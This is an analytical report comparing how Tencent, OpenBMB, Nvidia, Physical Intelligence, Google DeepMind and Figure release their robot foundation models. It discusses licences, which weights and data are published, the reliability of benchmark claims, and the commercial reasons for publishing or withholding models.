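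Another complication is the licence of the model's backbone, HY-Embodied-0.5, which Tencent published in April. The developer of *hy embodied mlx*, a version of the backbone for Apple computers, writes that this licence excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Apache 2.0 has no such exclusion. Tencent owns both models and can offer the later one on more generous terms, so the Apache licence probably governs the later model. A London company planning to sell a product built on it would still be wise to ask Tencent.

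The published weights do not cover everything in the report either. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) lists what Tencent released in June, and the only weights on the list are those trained on the handheld recordings. Tencent also offers a version fine-tuned for RoboTwin. The list does not include the policies that inserted USB plugs, so anyone who wants their 98% success rate would have to fine-tune the model and then repeat the rounds of correction on a robot.

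### MiniCPM-RobotManip

OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-RobotManip* is a VLA with 1.5 billion parameters, about a third as many as Xiaomi's model. OpenBMB released the weights and code under Apache 2.0. The weights take up 3.54 GB in OpenBMB's file list, so the model fits easily on a cheap graphics card.

OpenBMB focused on giving its small model, MiniCPM-RobotManip, a long memory. Most policies use only the latest images, so a robot may search a drawer it has already checked. Feeding in the previous 60 frames at every step would fix this, but it would take 125 trillion arithmetic operations each time. MiniCPM-RobotManip reuses its earlier calculations and adds only the newest frame, which takes 3.3 trillion operations, about 38 times fewer. OpenBMB says the memory can cover the past minute. The model also compresses each frame to a quarter of the usual number of units before the main network processes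 it.

OpenBMB reports that one set of weights handles all its test tasks and beats larger models, including $\pi_{0.5}$ and Alibaba's Qwen-VLA. Independent tests would make these claims more convincing.

The speed comparison may overstate the new model's advantage. OpenBMB measured 120 milliseconds per decision for its own model and 234 for $\pi_{0.5}$, both on an H100, an expensive data-centre chip. Yet Black and colleagues timed the closely related $\pi_0$ at 73 milliseconds on a consumer card, and Xiaomi's 4.7-billion-parameter model takes 80. Differences in software and settings probably explain the gap. People who care about speed could get a more relevant comparison by timing both models on their own computer.

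OpenBMB has also published a smaller companion model, *MiniCPM-RobotTrack*, which has 0.4 billion parameters and the same licence. It follows a person whom the user describes in words.

### The three releases compared

| | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | MiniCPM-RobotManip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Pretrained and adapted versions | Pretrained version and one for RoboTwin | One general version |
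| Code | For running the model | For running and fine-tuning | For running the model |
| Robot data | None announced | 2,163 of over 10,000 hours | None announced |
| Licence | Not given in the report | Apache 2.0 for weights, CC BY 4.0 for data | Apache 2.0 for weights and code |
| Commercial use | Depends on the licence supplied with the files | Allowed; users of the data must credit Tencent | Allowed |

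Tencent's release comes closest to open-source in the strict sense, because Tencent released a description of the data and a sample of it. OpenBMB's model page has no information about training data, so "open-weight, with code" is a more accurate description of that release.

Robbyant, Ant Group's robotics company, also publishes the weights and code for LingBot-VLA 2.0. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *From Foundation to Application* that they trained it on 50,000 hours of robot recordings and 10,000 hours of human video, which remained from about 90,000 and 20,000 hours after they discarded faulty or unsuitable material. The robot recordings cover 20 kinds of robot, including machines from the Chinese manufacturers Unitree and AgiBot. The model can control heads, waists, wheels and hands with fingers as well as arms.

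### Why they publish

The developers say little about why they publish. Cai and colleagues write that they released their model to help future research. The Tencent report is more specific and lists questions that Tencent would like outsiders to study, including whether sub-millimetre precision is worth the cost of a motion-capture cage. Anyone with the data could test this by adding errors to the positions and training on the result. Tencent would then learn whether it needs the cages without running the experiment itself.

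Outside commentators see a commercial strategy. BestHub's *HyVLA-0.5*, a repost of a Chinese technology article, describes the release as part of a plan to make it easier for robot manufacturers and application developers to get started. The Context similarly argues that Qwen would benefit in robotics from supplying the layer that everyone else builds on.

Adoption is the best-supported motive for publishing weights, although most of the evidence is about language models. Lambert and Brand's April 2026 study looks at how often people download Qwen models and how many new models they build from them. Heavy use gives a developer a reason to keep publishing, because engineers who know its models and tools are likely to use the next version too. But these counts don't measure revenue. A company can build a product on Qwen without paying Alibaba anything, and many downloads come from people who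 try a model once or from automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly.

The figures also don't show that the same thing will happen in robotics, where trying a model takes a robot and usually some fine-tuning. Tencent seems to have had a slower start, judging by early downloads. Tencent's *混元翻译模型2.0版本*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that also lists the company's robot models, showed 119 downloads of the pretrained policy and 122 of the RoboTwin version soon after release. The dataset of recordings had about 27,800 downloads, although one user fetching it in pieces may be counted many times. If the difference reflects real interest, researchers wanted the recordings more than the model.

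Still, there are some signs that others use the released weights. LeRobot, a popular software library for robot learning, has a version of Tencent's weights called *hy_vla_umi*, repackaged for the library without changing their values. Xiaomi's use of Alibaba's Qwen as a backbone is a stronger example of adoption, because a large company built its robot policy on a competitor's free model. It also shows the limits of releasing models for free, since Alibaba gained influence over how Xiaomi builds robots but Xiaomi owes it nothing for the model.

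Publishing weights can also help a latecomer win trust. When Xiaomi and Tencent released their policies, many laboratories were already using Physical Intelligence's. High scores in a report give these laboratories little reason to switch, but with the weights they can try the new model on their own robots. Publishing may also help with recruitment, because researchers like to work where others can see and use what they make, but the three releases offer no direct evidence of this.

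Free models can help companies' sales in different ways. A manufacturer benefits if free software makes its robots more useful, so Unitree and AgiBot gain from LingBot-VLA 2.0 even if they publish nothing themselves. Tencent sells cloud computing, and customers might rent computing time from it to fine-tune a free model. But Alibaba also has a cloud business and did not release RobotManip, so this motive cannot explain why the two companies acted differently.

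Chinese government policy favours both robots and openness. The government's annual work report of March 2025 listed embodied AI (AI that acts through robots) among the industries to foster, and the State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines, issued that August, called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. A company that publishes a robot model can therefore expect official approval, and perhaps support. But the same policies apply to Alibaba, which suggests that they encourage companies to publish but do not determine whether they do. Neither Tencent nor OpenBMB mentions government policy on its download pages.

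### Partial data and weaker models

A sceptic could say that these companies give away what they lose least by sharing. Tencent withheld about 80% of its recordings, and Xiaomi did not announce a release of its 738 hours of Lego and towel recordings. Both companies may also have better models that nobody outside has seen.

The complaint about data is largely right, because an outsider cannot repeat Tencent's pretraining with a fifth of the recordings. Size is a poor reason to withhold the rest. The published part takes up 18.8 terabytes, but Tencent split it into 22 pieces that people can download separately, and it could release more in the same way. According to topicqueue, another project, YUBI, has released 8,434 hours of two-handed recordings made with a similar gripper.

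Even so, 2,163 hours is a lot of data for most purposes. Tencent, for example, taught a new robot a task with 1.2 hours of data. A university group could use the published part to compare training methods, or combine it with other public datasets, as Alibaba did for RobotManip.

There is less evidence so far for the complaint about weaker models. A month after releasing its policy, Tencent published the weights of Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, which has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them at a time. It is several times the size of the June release, but it interprets scenes and plans actions rather than moving a robot's joints directly. On the harder setting of RoboTwin, Tencent's downloadable policy scored within 2.4 points of Alibaba's unpublished one, which scored 92.5%.

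Whether Xiaomi releases the weights of its next model will be a better test. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Guo, Jin and colleagues (2026) presented the successor in July, trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. It succeeded in 57.6% of attempts on the kitchen benchmark RoboCasa365, where the previous best was 46.6% and Alibaba reported 35.9% for RobotManip. They promised to release the code and the weights. If Xiaomi does so, a model that anyone can download will have a far higher reported score on that benchmark than the one Alibaba withheld. If Xiaomi breaks the promise, as Alibaba seems to have done with a similar one in its own report, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

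## Nvidia's Cosmos and GR00T: open models from a chip maker

Nvidia designs the chips that many AI developers use to train and run their models. It also publishes two families of robot models, Cosmos and GR00T. Cosmos models are world models, while GR00T models control robots, and the newer GR00T models are built on Cosmos. Most of these models are free to download, and Nvidia sells the computers they run on.

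### From separate tools to one model

Nvidia released the first Cosmos models in January 2025 and GR00T N1 in March. The Decoder's *Captive to industry, robots now dream of work* describes Nvidia's May 2025 announcement of GR00T N1.5, which showed how the two model families work together. A Cosmos model generates video of a robot doing a new task, and developers turn the video into training data for a GR00T model. Nvidia claimed that synthetic data cut N1.5's training time from about three months to 36 hours.

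At that stage Cosmos was a set of separate models. Predict generated video of what would happen next, Reason interpreted scenes, and Transfer generated scenes to a user's specification. In January 2026 Nvidia released new versions of all three, along with GR00T N1.6 (Nvidia, 2026). Developers who wanted a robot to both interpret a scene and predict what would happen next still had to connect several models. Cosmos 3, which Nvidia released on 31 May 2026, combined these abilities in one model.

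Cosmos 3.5 followed in October. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) mostly describes additions around the model: tools for training it further with less computing, and workflows for preparing data. There are also new checkpoints (saved sets of weights) for testing how a robot or car behaves in an interactive simulation.

### How Cosmos 3 works

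Cosmos 3 has two parts, which Nvidia calls towers. The reasoner is a vision-language model that interprets images, video and text. The generator starts from noise and refines it into video or movements, much as the action expert in $\pi_0$ does for movements alone. The generator always needs the reasoner, but the reasoner can run alone, for example to answer a question about traffic camera footage.

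Given the instruction "put all the bananas on the plate", the reasoner identifies the bananas, the plate and the robot's arm. The generator uses that information to produce video of the arm moving the bananas, and it can also output the corresponding joint angles and gripper positions.

Cosmos 3 can take movements as input as well as produce them, so after further training the same model can do three jobs. Write $o$ for the current images, $o'$ for the images that follow, $a$ for the movements in between and $\ell$ for the instruction:

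$$(o, a) \to o' \qquad\qquad (o, o') \to a \qquad\qquad (o, \ell) \to (o', a)$$

On the left, the model predicts the result of a planned movement, which is useful for testing policies. In the middle, it infers the movements behind a video, which turns plain video into training examples. On the right, it is a world action model and can control a robot.

Unlike Alibaba's RobotWorld, which receives only a sentence, Cosmos 3 can receive the exact movements, so it should be better suited to testing policies.

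Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* lists the training data as 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million examples with movements. Fewer than 1% of the examples contain movements, so most of what the model learned concerns how scenes look and change. That knowledge seems to help with control. When Nvidia trained policies with the same recipe, data and computing, starting from the Cosmos 3 checkpoint raised success on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark, from 28.1% to 36.8%. The gain is useful, but the better policy still failed in almost two thirds of attempts.

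The two original versions, Nano and Super, have 16 billion and 64 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, they need about 32 GB and 128 GB of memory. Nvidia recommends a workstation card for Nano and data-centre chips for Super. Both versions are much larger than the Chinese policies, which have 1.5 to 5 billion parameters. Nvidia later added Edge, a version with 4 billion parameters that can run on the robot's own computer.

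### What came with the weights

Nvidia released more than the weights of Cosmos 3:

- code and settings for adapting the model to a new robot or to a user's own video
- synthetic datasets covering robotics, physics, human motion, driving and warehouses
- a benchmark called HUE, which breaks each generated video down into yes-or-no questions about single facts, such as whether an object obeys gravity
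- versions already adapted to control a robot arm, one for a workstation and one for the robot's own computer
- packages for running the model quickly on Nvidia's chips

The technical report *Cosmos 3* releases the code, checkpoints, synthetic datasets and benchmark under the OpenMDW-1.1 licence. It also reports first places on several public rankings when it was written.

All the datasets on this list are synthetic. The list omits the 348 million training videos, so outsiders can adapt Cosmos 3 but cannot repeat its pretraining. Tencent's release has the same gap on a smaller scale. The missing videos hardly matter to a company that wants a working robot, since few companies could afford to train on them. They matter more to researchers who want to know why the model gets some physical events wrong, because the cause may be in the videos.

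### Three licences in eight months

An earlier version of Nvidia's Open Model License, dated 24 October 2025, ended the rights of anyone who bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail in the model without adding a similar one suited to their use. Those rights would "automatically terminate", so Nvidia did not have to send a notice.

Under this licence, a developer who switched off a filter for violent images to generate videos of car crashes would lose the right to use the model unless they replaced the filter with another suitable one. A robot owner who disabled the speed limit in the robot's own control software would probably not break the rule, because it covered only guardrails contained in what Nvidia supplied. The clause therefore did little about a robot's physical hazards.

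The same licence required companies that used a Cosmos model in a product to display the words "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos". It allowed commercial use, but Nvidia could change the terms to comply with new laws, and users then had to accept the changes or stop using the model.

In April, Nvidia (2026) issued a new licence, the Open Model Agreement. It has no guardrail clause and describes its grant of rights as irrevocable. The only exception is that a user who sues anyone, claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, loses the licence.

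A month later the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced that Nvidia would switch to the foundation's OpenMDW licence for Cosmos, GR00T and two other families of models. Kari Briski, a vice president at Nvidia, said the aim was a simpler and more consistent standard. In *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025), the foundation explains that ordinary software licences were never designed for model weights, and that many custom licences exclude certain users or uses. OpenMDW covers weights, data, code and documentation in one text, and appears to have no condition about guardrails.

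A model released under OpenMDW isn't necessarily open-source. As TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains, the licence sets out what users may do with whatever the publisher shares, but the publisher chooses what to share. A developer could release the weights under OpenMDW and withhold all the data.

In August the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences, to approve OpenMDW. Chestek, a lawyer, objected in *For Approval* that users could lose their rights "at the licensor's whim", and perhaps their whole business as a result. If she is right, OpenMDW offers less security than its reputation as a permissive licence suggests, and a company that depends on a Cosmos model should have its own lawyer read the text.

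Nvidia's robot models also don't all have the same terms, so users need to check each one. For GR00T 1.7, the version before GR00T 2, Nvidia's developer blog gives the licence as Apache 2.0, but a copy of an N1.7 model card on Hugging Face lists the older Nvidia licence. *GR00T-H*, a version for surgical robots, is for research and development only. The download page for *Cosmos-Reason2-2B* still has the older licence terms.

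### How GR00T 2 learns from people

Nvidia announced GR00T 2 on 9 November 2026 at a robotics conference in Austin, Texas. Earlier GR00T models were vision-language-action models (VLAs). *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes GR00T 2 as an "open frontier world action model" built on Cosmos.

The same network plans movements for very different robots. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that small modules for each type of robot convert the network's plan into motor commands. Alibaba handled the differences between robots by using one list of 80 numbers for all of them.

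A model that predicts video can learn from recordings without robots. Most of the training data for GR00T 2 shows people at work, filmed with cameras worn on their heads.

| Source | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Video of people at work | 402,730 | 92.3% |
| Handheld grippers, similar to Tencent's | 10,184 | 2.3% |
| Teleoperated robots | 23,500 | 5.4% |

Nvidia tested how much the human video contributed, using 72 tasks on a robot called Dexter. The physical robot succeeded in 50% of attempts without the video and 70% with all of it. Alibaba found almost no benefit from unconverted human video in its hardest simulated scenes, but it had only 1,933 hours of video. That may explain the difference, although the two companies also used different models and tests.

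In another test, people wearing cameras on their heads and wrists recorded four laboratory procedures. Dexter, which has two robotic hands, then had some success with all four, although nobody had teleoperated it through them. If this works for other laboratories, they could teach a robot by filming their staff, which is much easier than teleoperation.

Nvidia has published 100,000 hours of the human video, about a quarter of the total, and allows commercial use. Other developers can use these recordings even if they don't adopt GR00T 2.

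### What 95% success means

In the main test, on 50 tasks that the robot had not practised, GR00T 2 succeeded in 40% of attempts on average without any demonstrations. The average rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and to 95% with five. The five demonstrations for each task together took less than three minutes of robot time, and the fine-tuning took about 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Black and colleagues used at least 5 hours of recordings to fine-tune $\pi_0$ for a task, though their tasks were different.

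The way Nvidia chose the tasks makes these figures, including the 95% average, look better than they otherwise would. Infobae, citing the news site TechRepublic, reports that Nvidia picked the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already succeeded more than 80% of the time after five demonstrations.

As an invented example, suppose Nvidia had tried 100 tasks, and the model averaged 95% on the half that passed the cut and 40% on the other half. The average for all 100 would be 67.5%, which is 27.5 points lower than the result for the chosen tasks. The true gap depends on how many tasks Nvidia left out and how badly the model did on them.

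The task selection probably raised the other two averages as well, since a task that is easy to learn from five demonstrations is likely to be easier with one or none. The effect was less direct, because Nvidia did not choose the tasks by those scores. Without a demonstration, GR00T 2 averaged 40%, completing 40 of the 50 tasks at least once and never completing the other ten. If every task had the same number of attempts, the model succeeded about half the time on those 40 tasks.

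The test is therefore good evidence that the model quickly learns tasks that suit it, since it learns most of such a task from a single demonstration. But the test provides little evidence about how many tasks suit the model, which a factory owner would want to know before buying robots.

Some of Nvidia's other strong results depend on a second model. In tests with toys, a reasoning model split the assembly into steps, checked the robot's progress and generated GR00T 2's next instruction. The robot assembled each of three toys in at least 97 of 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 without the reasoning model. The extra model also slowed the robot, which waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions when sorting rubbish. Anyone repeating these results would need a suitable reasoning model as well as the weights of GR00T 2.

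Nvidia's researchers acknowledge other limits. GR00T 2 doesn't process touch directly, and it sometimes misses small errors such as a half-turned screw. A humanoid succeeded less than half the time when it had to wipe up a spill with a towel under its foot.

### Are the weights out?

GR00T 2 was apparently not available for download by 2 December 2026. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, had promised at the conference that Nvidia would publish the weights as open source in December, along with a smaller version called Turbo and the training method for transferring skills between robots. Maldonado (2026) noted on 18 November, in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*, that Nvidia had not yet named a licence.

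Nvidia again called the model open in a press release on 1 December. The next day, kv.by's *Nvidia представила ИИ-модели Nemotron 4* reported that Nvidia had promised to start early access soon. Early access could mean the promised download or a trial for approved users.

In the meantime, only selected partners had access to GR00T 2. Foxconn was using it in server manufacturing, Siemens was evaluating it for industrial uses, and Nexuni was testing it on laundry. The download will most likely carry the OpenMDW-1.1 licence, since Nvidia has adopted it for the GR00T family, but that is too uncertain to build a product on.

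Alibaba also wrote that it would release a robot model and apparently did not. Nvidia's promise is more believable because the company has published the weights of earlier GR00T models and of Cosmos 3, and has a clear commercial reason to publish these too.

### Free models and paid chips

Nvidia earns nothing from GR00T itself, but giving the model away can help it sell more of the hardware that people use with it. For example, a start-up that wants to build a robot for hotel laundries might never begin without a free model, because training one from scratch would cost more than it could raise. With GR00T, it can start by buying an Nvidia graphics card for fine-tuning, then rent or buy more Nvidia chips to run simulations. If the robot sells, every unit needs an onboard computer, and Nvidia would like that to be its Jetson Thor.

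Nvidia's own statements support this reading. In January its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the company's robot processors, CUDA software for programming chips, simulation software and open models as one "full stack". Storyboard18's *Nvidia lays out full-stack push to become the Android of general-purpose robotics* (2026) compares the strategy to the smartphone market, which a few platforms came to dominate. No public figure shows how many chips the free models have helped to sell.

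Free models could also reduce demand for chips, since Nvidia promotes them as a way to skip expensive pretraining, which uses a great many chips. The strategy makes sense if most companies that download Cosmos would never have bought the chips to train their own world model, or if robots with Nvidia computers inside eventually sell in large numbers. The first condition is probably true for small robotics companies, but the market for such robots barely exists yet.

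Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* suggests a more immediate reason for Nvidia to release open models. Export controls threaten part of Nvidia's revenue, and the price of renting its chips has fallen in some places. Open models give companies a reason to buy hardware and run AI themselves. The article is mainly about language models, but the same reasoning applies to a factory that wants to keep its camera images on site.

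Nvidia gives other reasons for publishing. It argues that no general model has been trained on data from a particular customer's robot, sensors and building, so customers need the weights to adapt the model. In the December press release, Briski also called open models "essential to American leadership".

 

### Does openness tie users to Nvidia?

The licences let users run the models on any chip, though critics can object that a free model from a chip maker leads its users towards one supplier. Neither of the two licences Nvidia wrote has a clause about hardware. GR00T 1.7 can also be exported to ONNX, a format that works with other manufacturers' chips.

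The pressure to stay with Nvidia's chips comes from its tools. Nvidia offers a product for every stage, from recording demonstrations to running the finished policy on the robot. Many of these tools are open-source and users can replace them one at a time, but the fastest way to run Cosmos 3 is a package made for Nvidia's chips. Users who switch to another chip lose that tuning and have to repeat their measurements. For example, the Turbo version of GR00T 2 takes 124 milliseconds per prediction on Jetson Thor, and a company that switched chips would have to test whether its robot could still react in time.

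Nvidia's design for a research humanoid uses the company's own Jetson Thor computer, so IT-Online's *Nvidia Isaac GR00T is a reference for academic research* (2026) is too generous in describing the design as needing no proprietary platforms. Members of the Cosmos Coalition, a group of partner companies, similarly train on Nvidia's cloud computers and contribute models and data in return, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei*.

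The objection is therefore right about hardware, but it is a weak argument against publishing weights. A customer who used Nvidia's models only through an online interface would depend on Nvidia for the model as well as the chips. A customer with the weights can pay engineers to move the model to another company's chips, though this may be expensive.

### A Chinese design inside an American model

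GR00T 1.7's backbone, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, uses the Qwen3-VL architecture, according to Nvidia's developer blog. Xiaomi also used Qwen3-VL, a model family from Alibaba, for its robot policy.

The blog's wording alone doesn't prove that Nvidia started from Alibaba's weights, because a developer can copy a model's architecture and train it from scratch. Nvidia probably did start from them, since the main advantage of copying an architecture so closely is being able to reuse the existing weights. The same question arises for the larger Cosmos-Reason2-8B. There is no clear public evidence either way on whether Cosmos 3 and GR00T 2 are linked to Qwen.

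Nvidia and Chinese companies depend on each other. Nvidia lists Xiaomi and the Chinese car maker Li Auto among the companies that use Cosmos for autonomous vehicles. Nvidia's research humanoid combines its Jetson Thor computer with a body from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, and the training data for GR00T 2 include recordings from a Unitree robot.

Of these ties, the ones that depend on hardware are easier for governments to cut than the ones that depend on open models. Nvidia and Xiaomi can keep using the models they have already downloaded, and Nvidia could train a replacement backbone for its next model. But a laboratory that needs another Unitree robot, or a car maker that needs more Nvidia chips, has to place a new order, which the American or Chinese government can block.

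## Physical Intelligence, Google DeepMind and Figure: partial release and closed models

Physical Intelligence, the San Francisco company behind $\pi_0$, published the weights of its robot policies until September 2025 but has withheld the weights of newer ones. Google DeepMind offers its Gemini Robotics models to selected partners and, in part, through an online interface. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, runs its Helix models only on its own machines.

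### What Physical Intelligence published

Physical Intelligence (2025) released the weights and code of $\pi_0$ on 4 February 2025 in a public repository called openpi. It released a variant, $\pi_0$-FAST, the same day. The variant follows instructions somewhat better but takes four to five times as much computation to run. In September, the company released the weights of the successor, $\pi_{0.5}$, which can tidy kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data.

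| Model | Announced | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 31 October 2024 | 4 February 2025 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 16 January 2025 | 4 February 2025 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 22 April 2025 | September 2025 |
| $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ | 17 November 2025 | No |
| $\pi_{0.7}$ | 16 April 2026 | No |

The list of posts on Physical Intelligence's website isn't enough by itself to confirm the last two rows, because it also omits the release of the $\pi_{0.5}$ weights, which appears only in the update notes of the company's *openpi* repository. But RepoPilot (2026), an automated summary of the repository from June, lists the same three models and no later ones. Unofficial notes in Chinese, *π₀.₇ (Pi-0.7) 训练范式与数据*, also report no open implementation of $\pi_{0.6}$, $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ or $\pi_{0.7}$. In October 2026 the company still linked to openpi only for $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$.

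Someone who downloads $\pi_{0.5}$ can run it on a graphics card with just over 8 GB of memory. Fine-tuning a small share of the parameters takes about 22.5 GB, which fits on a consumer RTX 4090. Fine-tuning all of them takes more than 70 GB, which requires a data-centre chip. The repository also has versions for particular robots and jobs, such as folding towels with the two-armed ALOHA.

RepoPilot lists the licence as Apache 2.0, but the model card for a converted copy, Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, lists Google's Gemma licence, presumably because the model's backbone comes from the Gemma family. Gemma's terms have traditionally prohibited certain uses that Apache 2.0 allows, so a company planning a product should read both licences.

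According to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, the published $\pi_{0.5}$ also lacks several components of the system in Physical Intelligence's paper, including subtask prediction. With that component, a robot told to "clean the kitchen" first chooses a smaller step, such as picking up a plate, and then works out the movements. Without it, users have to supply the steps or train the missing part themselves. Rivals that report beating $\pi_{0.5}$ probably compared their models with the published version. The lack of subtask prediction shouldn't matter much for a task such as inserting a plug, but it could for cleaning a kitchen.

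### Reasons for publishing, and the move to an API

In February 2025 Physical Intelligence called the release an experiment and warned that $\pi_0$ might not work on other people's robots. It wanted outsiders to try the model, report back and share larger datasets, and it argued that the robotics community would have to work together on the hardest problems. Co-founder Karol Hausman gave a more practical reason in a late 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *Training General Robots for Any Task*. He said the company cannot predict everything a new model can do, so it publishes models to get more people testing them. Outsiders had tried them on driving, surgical robots and farming, a wider range of uses than the company had imagined.

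By the time of that interview, the company had announced $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ without publishing its weights. It has explained why it now offers something else, but it has given no public reason for withholding that model or $\pi_{0.7}$.

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), published on 13 October, opened a waiting list for an API, an online interface that other companies' software can use. A customer uploads recordings from its own robot and starts a fine-tuning run on computers that Physical Intelligence manages. The hosted model then takes camera images from the customer and sends back movements. The company argues that adapting even a free model requires machine-learning infrastructure, computing power and complex data pipelines, and that an API spares customers this work. One early user, Almond, spent four days improving a model until its two-armed robot could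 smooth the edges of spacers that go into the robot itself. Another, Actor, uses Physical Intelligence's models to drive a wheel loader that fills dump trucks.

A hosted model depends on a good connection, and some early users had connection problems. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal for the industry* says Sunday Robotics moved its software from cloud servers onto its humanoid because home Wi-Fi was hurting performance. Some customers also have legal or contractual reasons to keep their data on site. *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, an article from the Chinese business site 钛媒体, lists private installation and data compliance among the usual difficulties of selling robot software.

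Physical Intelligence asks people on its waiting list whether they need to run the model locally. If the company allows this, the weights will be on computers that customers control, and a customer with enough skill could copy them. Withholding weights from the public therefore doesn't guarantee that they stay inside the company.

### Google DeepMind and Figure

Google DeepMind has not published the weights of any Gemini Robotics model, and its terms differ by version:

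- It announced Gemini Robotics in March 2025 and gave access to selected companies, which it called trusted testers.
- Gemini Robotics On-Device, from June 2025, runs on the robot's own computer. Trusted testers could fine-tune it.
- Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, turns images and instructions into movements, and Google limited it to selected partners.
- Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, released at the same time, interprets scenes and plans tasks. Developers in general could use it through Google's API.

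These were the terms at launch. In October 2026 Understanding Robots reported that Google still had a waiting list for its best robot models, about a year and a half after the first announcement.

The division in version 1.5 resembles one at Tencent, whose largest published robot model also interprets scenes while another model controls the joints. This division makes commercial sense because a planning model works with many kinds of robot and reveals little about how to control any of them. It is less useful to a laboratory that wants to study movement, because Google shares the movement model only with partners.

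Google DeepMind says it wants to become the "Android" of robotics, meaning the supplier of software for many manufacturers' robots. The comparison only partly fits, because phone makers can download and change Android's basic source code, while a robot maker that builds on Gemini Robotics depends on Google for continued access.

Figure announced Helix in February 2025 as the control system for its humanoids. It has published descriptions and videos, but no weights and no API for other manufacturers, so a university with a Unitree humanoid can draw on the ideas behind Helix but can't use the model itself. Understanding Robots notes that Figure has so far talked only about selling hardware and software together. Selling them together gives Figure control over how the robot behaves and gives customers one company to call when something breaks.

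Figure and Physical Intelligence have both used models published by other developers. Figure said at launch that the part of Helix that interprets scenes started from an open-weight vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that $\pi_{0.7}$ uses Google's open 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. So companies that withhold their robot models' weights still benefit from what others publish, as Alibaba benefited from public robot data.

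### The competitive case for withholding

None of these companies has set out a full commercial argument for keeping its weights, but the argument is easy to reconstruct:

1. Training data for robots are costly to collect.
2. The weights carry much of the value of those data.
3. Rivals can fine-tune published weights cheaply.
4. A company that sells neither chips nor cloud computing earns nothing from a download.

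A company that publishes its weights therefore pays for its rivals' training and gets nothing back. Some developers also cite safety as a reason not to publish.

#### How costly are the data?

If an hour of teleoperation costs 50 to 100 dollars in labour, the 10,000 hours behind $\pi_0$ would have cost 0.5 to 1 million dollars, not counting robots, sites and failed recordings. Ant Group's Robbyant kept about 50,000 of 90,000 recorded hours. At that rate, 10,000 usable hours would require 18,000 recorded hours, at a labour cost of 0.9 to 1.8 million dollars.

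This expense is out of reach for a university group but modest for a company with backers such as Jeff Bezos and OpenAI, and for the rivals it has most reason to worry about. Xiaomi reports using more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings for its latest policy. At the assumed rates, that much teleoperation would cost 5 to 10 million dollars in labour.

Sergey Levine, another co-founder of Physical Intelligence, makes a similar point in Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026). He says real-world data are "not actually that costly" and compares collecting them to building a house or a bridge. Collecting them takes money, equipment and trained people, he says, but any serious company can do it. He adds that a few companies' collections are now much larger than all the open datasets combined.

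The time needed to record the data may be better protection against rivals than the cost. A rival with 20 robots, each producing six usable hours a day, would need 84 working days, or about four months, to record 10,000 hours. It would also have to learn which recordings are worth making, which Levine considers a large part of the work. The premise is therefore true for small laboratories but rather weak for large competitors.

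#### How much of their value is in the weights?

Physical Intelligence found that 1 to 20 hours of recordings were enough to fine-tune $\pi_0$ for a variety of tasks. At the assumed wage, 20 hours cost 1,000 to 2,000 dollars. Anyone starting from the published weights can therefore get a working policy for a tiny fraction of what the original recordings cost, although harder tasks need more data.

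But the weights don't replace the recordings. The new owner cannot train a different design on the recordings, remove the bad ones or relabel them. Labelling matters a great deal for $\pi_{0.7}$ because, according to the Chinese notes, a model that learns from good and bad attempts without labels to distinguish them ends up performing somewhere in between. Physical Intelligence therefore labelled recordings with how fast and how well the robot did the task, and whether it made a mistake. A user can ask the finished model for high-quality movements without mistakes. The company credits this training recipe, more than the model's architecture, for the results.

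The company published the recipe in its paper. A rival with its own recordings can try it without the weights, which suggests that technical reports also give away a large share of the value. Tencent did something similar when it reproduced the method behind $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ to compare against its own method.

#### Do rivals use the weights to catch up?

The memory requirements of $\pi_{0.5}$ are low enough to make fine-tuning practical, but the strongest rivals may not need to fine-tune it. Policies from Xiaomi, Tencent and Alibaba all beat $\pi_{0.5}$ in at least some tests. The developers ran most of these tests themselves, though Alibaba's policy also led the public RoboChallenge leaderboard. Xiaomi's policy, the first of the three, came out in February 2026, ten months after Physical Intelligence announced $\pi_{0.5}$.

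None of the three companies started from the weights of $\pi_{0.5}$, although their designs resemble the one Black and colleagues described in 2024. If Physical Intelligence had kept $\pi_{0.5}$ private, the three would probably have caught up almost as quickly, but they would have had more trouble proving that they had caught up.

Rivals cannot download $\pi_{0.7}$ and run the same comparison, so it remains unknown how far ahead the model is. This uncertainty is useful to a company looking for customers and investors. But the gap may also be large, and withholding the newest models may work.

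Companies that would sell the same service are a more serious commercial threat. Apache 2.0 lets anyone host a model, add a convenient interface and charge for it. If Physical Intelligence published $\pi_{0.7}$, a cloud company with spare chips could offer fine-tuning at a lower price, without having paid for any training data. The third premise applies well to this competitor because it needs no robotics research of its own.

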